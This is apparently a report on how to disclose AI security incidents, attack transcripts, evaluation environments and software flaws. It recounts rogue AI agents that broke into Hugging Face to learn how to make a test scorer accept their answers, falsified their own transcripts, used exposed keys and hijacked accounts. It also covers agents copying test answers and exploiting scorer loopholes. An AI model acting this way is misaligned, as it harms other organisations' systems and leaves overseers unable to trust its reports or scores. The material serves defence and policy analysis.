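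Hugging Face's first notice, on 16 July, reported little more than the break-in. It didn't name the attacker because the company didn't yet know who it was. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had seen one of OpenAI's host names and the storage account that held the files. OpenAI learned of the break-in from the public notice, but the two companies established the connection by comparing secrets and indicators in private, so neither had to publish a password.

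Hugging Face's later timeline is much more detailed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by a technology company, notes that the timeline quotes commands word for word and gives times to the minute. The timeline also explains that a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic. Other organisations that the same agents reached could use this to search their own logs again.

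By then some of the commands had lost their value, because Hugging Face had closed the holes that let the agents in. OpenAI had also reported flaws to the maker of Artifactory, the software through which its agents had escaped. Willison noted that the release notes for a repaired version listed eight CVEs. The techniques will probably stay useful for longer. noze argues that three ordinary configuration mistakes, of a kind found in many organisations, made the break-in serious. Attackers can look for the same mistakes elsewhere, but owners can correct them once they know about them, and noze gives readers four questions to ask about their own systems.

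OpenAI published less of the exact text. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, its researchers showed samples of the messages the agents had sent one another (SiliconANGLE, *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge*, 2026). Its 37-page report, published on 26 August, contained no code, none of those messages and no copy of the prompt the agents had received (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The report gave a hypothetical message instead and called one affected company "Organization 1".

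METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, provided the most information about the agents' reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of that reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, for intellectual property reasons, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

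The agents' reasoning improved the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face, as quoted by Schneier on Security, had inferred that the agents expected to find a test's reference solutions on its site and were trying to cheat. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as honest. A defender who knew only the commands might have tried to protect the wrong files.

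But these records are hard to use. The agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of those it examined. Anyone who trains a monitor on such transcripts should check them against logs that the agents couldn't alter. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Publishing all 1,300 transcripts would have helped well-funded researchers much more than a small company's security staff.

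OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR said at the top that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction. A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to have complete transcripts and to be able to run the models themselves, neither of which requires publishing the transcripts.

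### What outsiders found with published data

In early September the Nightingale Collective, a research group, described another swarm of agents, apparently OpenAI's, that had been posting messages on a dormant German wiki. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, there were about 18,000 posts, and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. The group also released data, which Willison turned into a database that anyone could search.

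Others used the data to find more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to an AI agent and had it look for the odd names and phrases that the swarm had used. Within hours he was sharing sites that the original report hadn't mentioned. Volunteers soon traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, though most of the finds were small and many hadn't been independently confirmed.

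These names and phrases worked as indicators, and publishing them barely helped attackers. A criminal can change indicators once they become public, but the swarm's old posts were already on the web, and OpenAI had no reason to disguise them. For an incident like this, the identifying details are probably among the safest parts of a transcript to publish and the most useful to other victims.

Live secrets, such as working access keys, are the exception. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents searched the web for exposed access keys and used them to download public crime statistics from an FBI site. In the process, they wrote one user's key into a public log at Vanderbilt University. A researcher who posted that log as evidence would have exposed the key again. The Nightingale Collective redacted its published findings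 because of material exposed in the original server logs.

Later in September Wiedermann-Möller found earlier activity at Hugging Face itself. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that agents had taken over two user accounts by 13 May and used them to send unusually formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no sign that the agents had succeeded or that the activity was part of the July attack.

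OpenAI answered that its August report had disclosed the 13 May event. The report says an agent used an exposed Hugging Face user token that day to look for a file, but the researchers thought the probing went further. Outsiders can check this using the files and account records, which they couldn't have done with OpenAI's summary alone.

Wiedermann-Möller said that catching the May activity at the time could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI would have had to notice that activity before it could publish anything about it. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned their agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found the activity. Publishing enough detail for outsiders to search for such activity can therefore also help the company that publishes it, by revealing incidents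 it missed.

### Why AI companies' threat reports have few indicators

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports on criminals and spies who misuse their models. Security staff have complained that the reports contain too few indicators to act on. A report that describes an attack but gives no addresses or file fingerprints can't help a company check whether it was a victim.

*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research firm Forrester, defends the threat reports that AI companies publish. It argues that critics expect these companies to write like the most experienced security companies, and that only the AI companies can see how attackers use their models. The reports have shown, for example, that attackers mostly use AI to speed up familiar methods such as phishing. Forrester also calls the reports marketing, since they show customers that the company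 detected and stopped the misuse.

The companies may not have some of the missing indicators, because a provider sees an attacker's prompts and the model's replies but often not what happened on the victim's network. If it has an address or a piece of malware, it may prefer to give it privately to the victims or the police. The exact prompts would be useful to other attackers, and the model's reasoning may be useful to competitors, which is presumably part of what OpenAI meant by intellectual property. These reasons for withholding material apply less to addresses and account names.

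The complaint is strongest when victims need to search old logs, because even an outdated indicator can reveal a past break-in, much as the swarm's odd phrases revealed more sites. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne, who reviewed the May evidence, wants AI companies to release more data whenever their agents affect other people's systems. Victims searching their logs would often find a short list of dates, accounts and addresses more useful than a long description of the attack.

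### What to leave out

Publishers have several ways to remove the most dangerous layers, and each takes something away from defenders as well.

| Practice | Example | What readers can still do | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all attacks and code | *Rapid Response* | Repeat and extend the tests | Keeping the attacks from people who only copy |
| Quote a sample and paraphrase the rest | METR | Follow the agents' motives | Checking the wording, or training a monitor on it |
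| Replace a company's name | OpenAI | Follow the events | Finding out whether that company's users need to act |
| Give only broad results | Maple and colleagues | Compare systems | Training or testing a filter |

Paraphrase works well for an agent's reasoning, because most readers want to know why the agent acted and don't need its exact words. It works less well for commands, which a defender may need word for word to search a log. METR's brackets are worth copying because they mark where the original text is missing. An unmarked edit could mislead someone who trains a filter on the transcript.

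Broad results are safer to publish, but they don't help anyone build a defence. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* notes that most work on new jailbreaks presents an attack method, while few papers release a set of test prompts. This seems backwards for security. A capable attacker can use the method for a long time, while a fixed set of prompts soon loses much of its value against a hosted model whose provider has trained on it. Defenders need those prompts to check their filters.

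As a compromise, researchers can publish the technique and the success rates, and send the exact prompts on request to people who make or test filters. Someone has to check the requests, and small companies may not know whom to ask or may wait weeks for an answer. But Peng and colleagues' result suggests that a filter maker may need only one working example of each technique, and its filter could then protect many small companies that never see the transcript.

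## What happens when evaluation environments are made public?

A public evaluation environment lets anyone run new attacks, whereas a transcript only records past ones. Attackers can use the environment to practise or to train their own agents, and AI models can learn the answers, which makes the test unreliable. Both risks depend on which parts of the environment are public.

### What an environment contains

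ExploitGym, the set of 898 hacking tasks described earlier, has most of the usual parts. The target is a flawed program, browser engine or operating-system kernel, and the agent can request a reset to a clean state after a failed attempt. The agent gets a description of the flaw and tools such as a command line. When it submits the secret string, called a flag, a second AI agent reads the log to check that the first agent used the intended flaw. Reference solutions, where they exist, may be patches, working exploits or written explanations.

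| Part | What attackers gain | What defenders gain | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A copy to attack in private | A place to try patches and detection rules | Small, unless it contains an answer |
| Task text | A description of the flaw | The same description | Models can recognise the task |
| Tools | Less work to set up an agent | The same saving | Small |
| Scoring code | Automatic feedback for training | A way to check repairs and find scoring errors | Models can learn to satisfy the scorer without solving the task |
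| Reference solutions | Possibly a working attack | An example to test defences against | Models can memorise or look up the answer |

CAISI found that agents had discovered the solution to one hacking task in a configuration file, where somebody had included it by accident.

Public scoring code also affected what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. METR found that the agents already had the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to satisfy the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these answers, called flags, were easy to work out from ExploitGym's public code, but some agents had read that the scorer also required a second check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include that check, so the break-in gained them nothing.

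When Wang and colleagues released ExploitGym, every flaw in it already had a patch. The release therefore saved attackers some work but didn't reveal any secret flaws.

### Practice for attackers

As with public detection rules, attackers can rehearse on a private copy without alerting anyone. They can restart as often as they like, while a real login page may lock the account after a few failures. Suppose an agent's attack works on 5% of attempts. It has a 14% chance of getting into a target that locks it out after three attempts, but a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts on a private copy that resets each time. The attacker can then use the successful version against the real target.

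*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker with little computing power could improve an agent. The study used an open-weight model and a public set of "capture the flag" tasks, in which players solve security puzzles to find a flag. The attacker could let the agent retry, give it more steps, have it rewrite its own instructions or working method, or train the model on its own successful attempts. With the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, the agent's score rose by more than 40% relative to its starting point, which would take a score of 50%, for example, to more than 70%.

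The 40% increase can't be assumed to apply to break-ins at real companies, because the tasks came from a contest for high-school students, the model is now old, and some of the methods work only if the agent can start again after a failure. But all of the methods rely on the agent knowing whether it has succeeded, and a published scorer provides that information.

Training can also improve agents. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites CTF-Dojo, a project that trained agents on 486 successful runs and raised their scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. CTF-Dojo generated its 658 environments automatically from public material. A capable attacker could generate environments the same way, so withholding one more of this kind probably wouldn't delay them much.

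Researchers who build attack agents use public environments. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), for example, tested a system of open-weight agents on ExploitGym and two older sets of tasks. There is little evidence about whether criminals use them too, because they would practise on their own machines.

### Tests that models have already seen

The best-documented case of a benchmark becoming less useful over time is SWE-bench Verified, which measures programming rather than hacking. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result.

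In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task never mentioned but the model had memorized from the project's release notes.

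OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the whole set). Many of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores, while remembered answers raise them. Subtracting a fixed amount from a model's score therefore cannot recover its true ability. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

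A model that hasn't memorised an answer may still look it up during the test. *CTFusion*, by Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), describes an agent that solved 12.6% of a set of old contest tasks without web search and 24.1% with it. Some of the extra successes may have been legitimate, since human players also search for techniques. But the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly. In one case it installed the test's software package and used it to get the answer.

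Lee and colleagues also found that agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks but only 6.3% of the tasks in live contests, which had no published solutions yet, though the live tasks may have been harder. In another experiment, they told agents not to use prior knowledge of the task, and successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This suggests the agents had remembered some answers, although the instruction may also have discouraged them from using ordinary knowledge.

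Other studies found much less copying. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's old logs and found that agents had looked up the solution in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks. Milner and colleagues examined 1,056 flags that agents recovered in four public sets of tasks. Careless design was a bigger visible problem than publication in these tasks. In 151 cases the environment exposed the flag without the agent having to carry out the attack, while in 17 the agent remembered or looked up the answer.

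The 17 cases are probably an undercount. Remembered answers can't always be identified from the logs, because an agent that remembers a solution can still carry out each step of the attack as if it had worked the solution out.

How often a model copied answers also doesn't show how much the copying inflated its score. The blog moogician describes a programming model that copied answers from the version history in 24.4% of its runs on SWE-bench. Correcting for this lowered its score from 81.4% to 76.2%, so it could apparently have solved most of the tasks where it copied anyway.

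The danger of an inflated score depends on the test. On a hacking test, a remembered answer makes a model look more capable of attacks than it is, so its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, training on the published prompts makes a model look safer than it is. Secrecy is therefore more valuable for tests of safeguards than for tests of hacking ability. But a hacking test becomes less useful once most models score near the top, because it can no longer show a large improvement.

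### Finding mistakes in the scoring

People who can read an environment's tasks and scoring code can find its mistakes. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a public test of web agents in which an agent gave the length of a journey as "45 + 8 minutes" and the scorer accepted it, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known flaws, had a more serious problem. Its scorer let agents pass some tasks by crashing the server instead of using the intended flaw. Hamin and Edelman found this in at least 4.8% of CAISI's runs, even though CAISI used its own version with some private tasks. ddkang explains in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the developers later closed loopholes in the public version, which lowered agents' success rates. CAISI planned to adopt the changes, so its partly private version stood to benefit from work on the public one.

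When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the new benchmark's public tasks were broken. Models' best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Some tasks' tests accepted incomplete fixes.

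An auditor with private access could have found these mistakes too, but publication reaches people the test's owner wouldn't have thought to ask. It also lets outsiders check a complaint for themselves instead of choosing whom to believe.

### Did public environments improve defences?

There is some evidence from simulations that public evaluation environments help defenders, but hardly any from real networks. The CAGE Challenges are public contests in which AI agents defend a simulated computer network. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) used the environment from the second contest to train a new type of defender and compare it with the two best entries. The new agents did about as well as one of those entries against attackers that weren't used in their training. This comparison would have been difficult without a shared environment.

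Attackers can also train in public environments. *Trident* (2026) trained an attacking agent that worsened the scores of four defenders from a later CAGE contest by an average of 628%. Scores can worsen by more than 100% because defenders can keep losing points. The defenders had learned to recognise a few scripted attackers, so they were badly prepared for one that adapted. Their developers could now train them against a better attacker, but until they do, a good score in the public environment may give users false confidence.

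*NetForge RL*, a newer training environment by Jankowski (2026), reserves some scenarios for evaluation. This helps show whether a defender has learned a general skill or only the training scenarios.

ExploitGym can help defenders more directly. Its users can switch standard protections, such as moving a program's data to unpredictable places in memory, on and off to measure how much each one hinders an attack. Wang and colleagues found that these protections greatly reduced agents' success but didn't eliminate it. This finding can help people choose protections, but it doesn't show that anyone has since built a better one.

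### Attack and repair on unpublished flaws

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, compared attack and repair in five environments they kept private. Four involved flaws they had investigated themselves, and the fifth was a protocol variant they built for the study. Some of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing those environments would have revealed them to attackers.

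Seven AI systems tried to exploit the flaws and to repair them. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A repair also had to keep the software working.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair was ahead of exploitation in two environments and behind in three. The researchers also tested three systems on 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws (175) than it exploited (161), but that difference could be due to chance.

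All three did far better on the public flaws than the seven systems did in the private environments. Heldt and colleagues warn against putting this gap down to answers the three had seen in training. The tasks, the scoring and the AI systems all differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of publication.

In some runs, the systems got a hint about where in the source code the flaw was. Hints raised the average repair score by 0.11 in environments A and B and by 0.19 in D1. In C and D0, the score stayed at zero even with hints.

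A public disclosure gives attackers the same hint. In a smaller experiment with one system, GPT-6 Sol, the researchers compared matched runs with and without hints. For repair, the hint improved one pair out of nine and left the others unchanged. For attack, it improved one pair out of seven, worsened two and left four unchanged. The same information needn't help both sides equally, but seven attack pairs are far too few to show which side usually gains more, and some of those pairs also used different settings.

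A repair that stops the known attack may still leave the flaw open to another. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 periods during the defenders' work when the original exploit no longer succeeded and the software wasn't changing. In 92 of them (18%), another exploit succeeded. The periods included unfinished repairs, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% isn't the failure rate of finished patches.

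If a published environment's scorer tries only one known exploit, it will accept some repairs that don't work, and an agent trained with that scorer may learn to block the exploit without removing the flaw. The publisher could release one exploit for defenders to work with and keep several others private for the final test.

The researchers chose the five environments from software they knew well so that they could check the exploits and repairs. A different five environments might have favoured repair. The study is good evidence that neither side is always ahead, but it can't show how often attackers are ahead.

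### What to hold back

Publishers can protect an environment in several ways, and most of these leave attackers something to practise on.

| Option | Can attackers practise? | Can models learn the answers? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks and a private test set | Yes, on the public tasks | Yes, for the public tasks | Only the public part |
| Delayed release | After the delay | After the delay | After the delay |
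| Marker strings | Yes | Less often, if developers filter them out | Yes |
| Access for vetted researchers | Only if the material leaks | Less often | Only those admitted |

SWE-bench Pro uses the first option. Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* reports that its 1,865 tasks come from public, held-out and commercial collections of code. If a model scores 80% on the public tasks and 60% on the private ones, it may have seen answers to the public tasks, or the private tasks may be harder. The test's owner can check this with an older model, trained before the public tasks came out, which should score about the same on both sets if they are equally difficult.

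Private tasks can still leak. Anyone who tests a hosted model has to send the tasks to its provider and trust the company not to train on them. Tasks can also be stolen. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset during the July 2026 incident.

Delaying publication lets a test use each task while it is still new. Lee and colleagues enter agents in live hacking contests, hundreds of which take place every year. To keep the agents from distorting the rankings, they all share one team account, and the system submits only the first correct answer to each task. However, the tasks keep changing, so a rise in scores from one year to the next may only mean that the contests got easier. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends clearly labelling each version of the tasks and scorers, which at least shows readers what has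 changed.

A marker string, often called a canary string, is an unusual piece of text that a publisher puts in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for it and remove the files that contain it. OpenAI recommends using marker strings along with password protection. Adding one takes almost no effort, but it relies on developers to filter their data, and somebody who explains a solution on a blog may leave the string out. Markers wouldn't have solved the problem with SWE-bench Verified, because the original fixes were on GitHub before the test existed. They also don't stop an agent from looking up an answer during a test.

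Heldt and colleagues restricted access to their environments and invited researchers to request it. They published anonymised scores so that anyone can recalculate their results. Restricting access keeps the unpatched flaws private, but outsiders can't rerun the tests without permission.

For an environment built from old, patched flaws, it is probably best to publish the targets, the scoring code and many tasks, with marker strings, and to keep a separate test set private. Attackers would gain little that they couldn't build themselves, while defenders would get a place to practise and outsiders could correct the scoring. If a flaw is still unpatched, publishing the target alone can reveal it, so the whole environment should stay private until owners have had time to install a patch.

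## How do the ways of disclosing compare?

The ways of disclosing a software flaw differ in who hears about it first, how long everyone else waits, and what pushes the maker to fix it.

| Way of disclosing | Who learns first | When everyone learns | What pushes the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Everyone | At once | Attacks and angry customers |
| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | The maker, sometimes through a coordinator | On a date fixed in advance, or after the patch | The deadline |
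| Early sharing with vetted firms | The maker, then selected companies | Usually when the patch comes out | Requests from those companies, or a deadline |
| Government first | The maker and a public authority | Possibly never | The law, if it requires a fix |
| Indefinite secrecy | Whoever found the flaw | After a leak or a second discovery | Nothing from outside |

In Mitra and Ransbotham's alert data, full disclosure made attacks happen sooner but did not change their number much. The case for the other options therefore depends partly on whether makers respond to pressure.

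### Why a deadline can beat both extremes

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a software maker that decides when to release a patch. The maker bears only part of its customers' losses, so left alone it usually releases the patch later than would be best for society. A disclosure deadline makes delay more expensive for the maker.

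A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose developing a patch in τ days costs the maker $36 million divided by τ, so faster patches cost more. Customers lose $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers find it anyway, and $100,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. The maker bears a quarter of these losses, and everyone installs the patch the day it comes out.

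| Policy | Patch arrives | Cost of the patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite secrecy | Day 120 | $0.3 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| 60-day deadline | Day 60 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Immediate disclosure | Day 38 | $0.9 million | $3.8 million | $4.7 million |

Immediate disclosure produces the fastest patch, but customers spend 38 days exposed to every attacker. With a 60-day deadline, the maker finishes the patch on day 60, because waiting one more day would save it about $10,000 in patching costs but add $25,000 to its share of the losses.

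The best deadline drops from 60 days to about 42 if more attackers find the flaw by themselves and losses during the secret period double. If AI cuts the cost of patching to a quarter of what it was, the best deadline drops from 60 days to 30.

Arora, Telang and Xu also found that giving a maker more time doesn't always lead to a better patch. When some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature, the public body can set a shorter deadline, though this may hurt users who can't protect themselves.

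The model assumes that the maker can fix the flaw. A general weakness to jailbreaks may have no fix, so a deadline could simply set the date on which losses rise.

### Do makers respond?

Software makers seem to release patches sooner once a flaw is public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied flaws recorded by CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. After disclosure, a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if disclosure raised the daily chance of a patch from 1% to 2.5%, the median wait would fall from about ten weeks to four. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and were slower when the disclosure didn't come from CERT/CC.

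The study did not assign disclosures at random. Disclosure looks more effective than it is when researchers publish because a patch is nearly ready, and less effective than it is when they publish because the maker is ignoring them. The study is still better evidence about makers than the Cyentia data, which measured how quickly owners install patches.

CERT/CC has long published flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch, though it makes exceptions. Google's Project Zero set a 90-day deadline. According to Google Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025), its researchers had previously let vendors set the date, and many fixes took more than six months, while some never came. Under the deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, counting a short grace period. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years.

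These figures have no comparison group, and makers may have become faster for other reasons. Some makers also prioritized Project Zero's reports over those without a deadline, so some of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for other flaws.

### Shorter deadlines since November 2026

From 2021, Project Zero waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing details of the flaw, so that people had time to install the patch. It ended that wait on 13 November (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The team now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw to the maker, whenever the patch arrives. It plans to cut this period to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

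Silvanovich's two main reasons are that other people, including attackers, are more likely to find the same flaw, and that AI can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the extra 30 days created a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one.

The table shows how many days users would have between the patch and the published details. A negative number means the details come first.

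| Patch released | Old rule | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Day 47 | 30 | 43 | 13 | −17 |
| Day 75 | 30 | 15 | −15 | −45 |
| Day 90 | 30 | 0 | −30 | −60 |

The current rule is better than the old one for users of products whose makers patch within 60 days. The 30-day rule will be much worse for users unless makers patch faster. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) lists 57 flaws reported and resolved in 2026 by 3 November, and their median repair time works out at 42 days. Thirty-eight took more than 30 days, and 21 of those took more than 60. Repair times are probably longer overall, because these figures leave out flaws that makers were still fixing. Another six flaws had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

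Makers told Project Zero that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws, and that some of them might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. The gradual schedule is meant to avoid this. The change may not speed up patches by itself. In 2020 the team tried publishing on day 90 regardless of when the patch came, and reported no significant difference in how fast makers wrote patches. The shorter periods are a stronger incentive, but nobody has tested them yet.

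Google Project Zero gives vendors seven days to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It can also delay publication to prevent very widespread harm, and has done so five times in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a similar change for the flaws its models find. For reports made from 1 January 2027, the company will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90. It argues that other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw and that models can help write the patch. These arguments match the two changes in the example above.

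Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a deadline, because attackers are as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. Varying the deadline with severity, as Anthropic does, makes more sense if the aim is to limit damage, but it gives maintainers a small incentive to understate a flaw's severity. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally defers to the maintainer's severity rating, so a lower rating could turn a 30-day deadline into a 45-day one.

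In June 2025, OpenAI published a looser policy for disclosing flaws it finds in other companies' software, deliberately leaving the timing open. This suits maintainers who are trying to fix the flaws but puts little pressure on those who aren't.

### Announcing that a flaw exists

Project Zero also publishes a notice much earlier, within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. According to Willis (2025), it is mainly for companies that build on other companies' components. A phone maker can't protect its customers until it adds the chip maker's fix to its own software, and with an early notice, it knows to ask for that fix.

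Willis calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That description was reasonable in 2025, when searching a large product took skilled people a long time. By November 2026 the public list showed more than 20 unfixed flaws in Apple's image-decoding software. An attacker with a good model could use the list to choose where to search, though image decoders were already an obvious target.

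Companies that build on an AI model could receive a similar notice when testers find a serious weakness in it, without the prompt that exposes it. The companies could then limit what the model is allowed to do until the developer has a fix.

### Sharing with vetted firms

Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has given security companies details of flaws shortly before patches come out, so they can prepare detection rules and protect their customers from the first day.

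The difficulty is keeping the details inside the group. In July 2025 attackers began exploiting the SharePoint flaw mentioned earlier just before Microsoft released its patch, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from the programme. The timing was suspicious, but attackers could have found the flaw themselves. In August Microsoft stopped giving exploit code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Those companies would instead get a written description when the patch came out.

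Even a small risk of a leak adds up across many recipients. If each of 100 recipients has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a flaw, the chance that at least one will is about 10%. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties. It says such arrangements have led to more leaks and slower patches, and the rules for who was included were inconsistent.

Restricting information too tightly also has drawbacks. According to Tech Brew, firms in Anthropic's Project Glasswing initially worked under confidentiality agreements that they had requested. Anthropic relaxed the terms in May 2026, and Quartz (2026) reports that partners could then share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under the usual disclosure rules.

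Vulnerability markets combine private sharing with payment. In the Zero Day Initiative, for example, a security company buys a flaw from a researcher, tells the software's maker and adds protection to its own products before a patch exists. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey found that attacks on flaws handled this way came later and were fewer, but only the 2012 journal version of their study found a lower risk of exploitation.

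Neither version can separate the effect of paying researchers from the effect of telling the maker privately, and the buyers choose which flaws to buy. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again*, Kannan and Telang (2005) identified a conflict of interest in theory, because a company that sells early protection benefits when people without it are in danger and so may be tempted to leak flaws. They found that an unregulated market of this kind would almost always do worse than a public coordinator such as CERT/CC.

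A buyer can also keep a flaw secret and use it for attacks. Brokers sell exploits to governments, and an exploit is valuable to them only until the maker fixes the flaw. So we can't infer much from payment about whether a market helps defenders, unless the buyer has to report the flaw.

### Telling a government first

China's 2021 rules set a two-day limit for reporting flaws to the industry ministry and forbid anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. Later that year, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, whose researcher had reported a very serious flaw in the logging program Log4j to its maintainers but not promptly to the ministry.

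China's government can use early reports of flaws to warn important organisations or to attack. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report, Cary and Del Rosso traced how the ministry's system shares flaws with bodies connected to China's intelligence service. Their findings show that the service could get the reports early, but not how often it uses them in attacks.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed a narrower duty since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users, but the law doesn't make the full report public.

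The duty covers only exploited flaws, so at least one attacker already knows about each of them. That makes the collection less dangerous than one containing every unpatched flaw. In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security experts objected that many agencies would soon have details of unpatched flaws, and that one break-in could expose them all. The final law lets authorities delay passing on a report for security reasons. It is too early to tell whether the duty has reduced attacks.

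### Secrecy without a date

Keeping a flaw secret indefinitely works only if nobody else finds it and nobody leaks it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 secret exploits and the flaws they used. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years, and outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws each year.

At that rate, a flaw has a 1.4% chance of a second discovery within 90 days. If AI raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 50%, the chance would be about 16%. Some increase seems likely. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 published findings where the maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw.

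A leak can also do far more harm than someone else discovering the same flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a Windows flaw for years through an exploit called EternalBlue, and told Microsoft only after losing control of its tools. A group published the exploit in April 2017, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw. The WannaCry ransomware used it in May to infect organisations that hadn't updated, including British hospitals.

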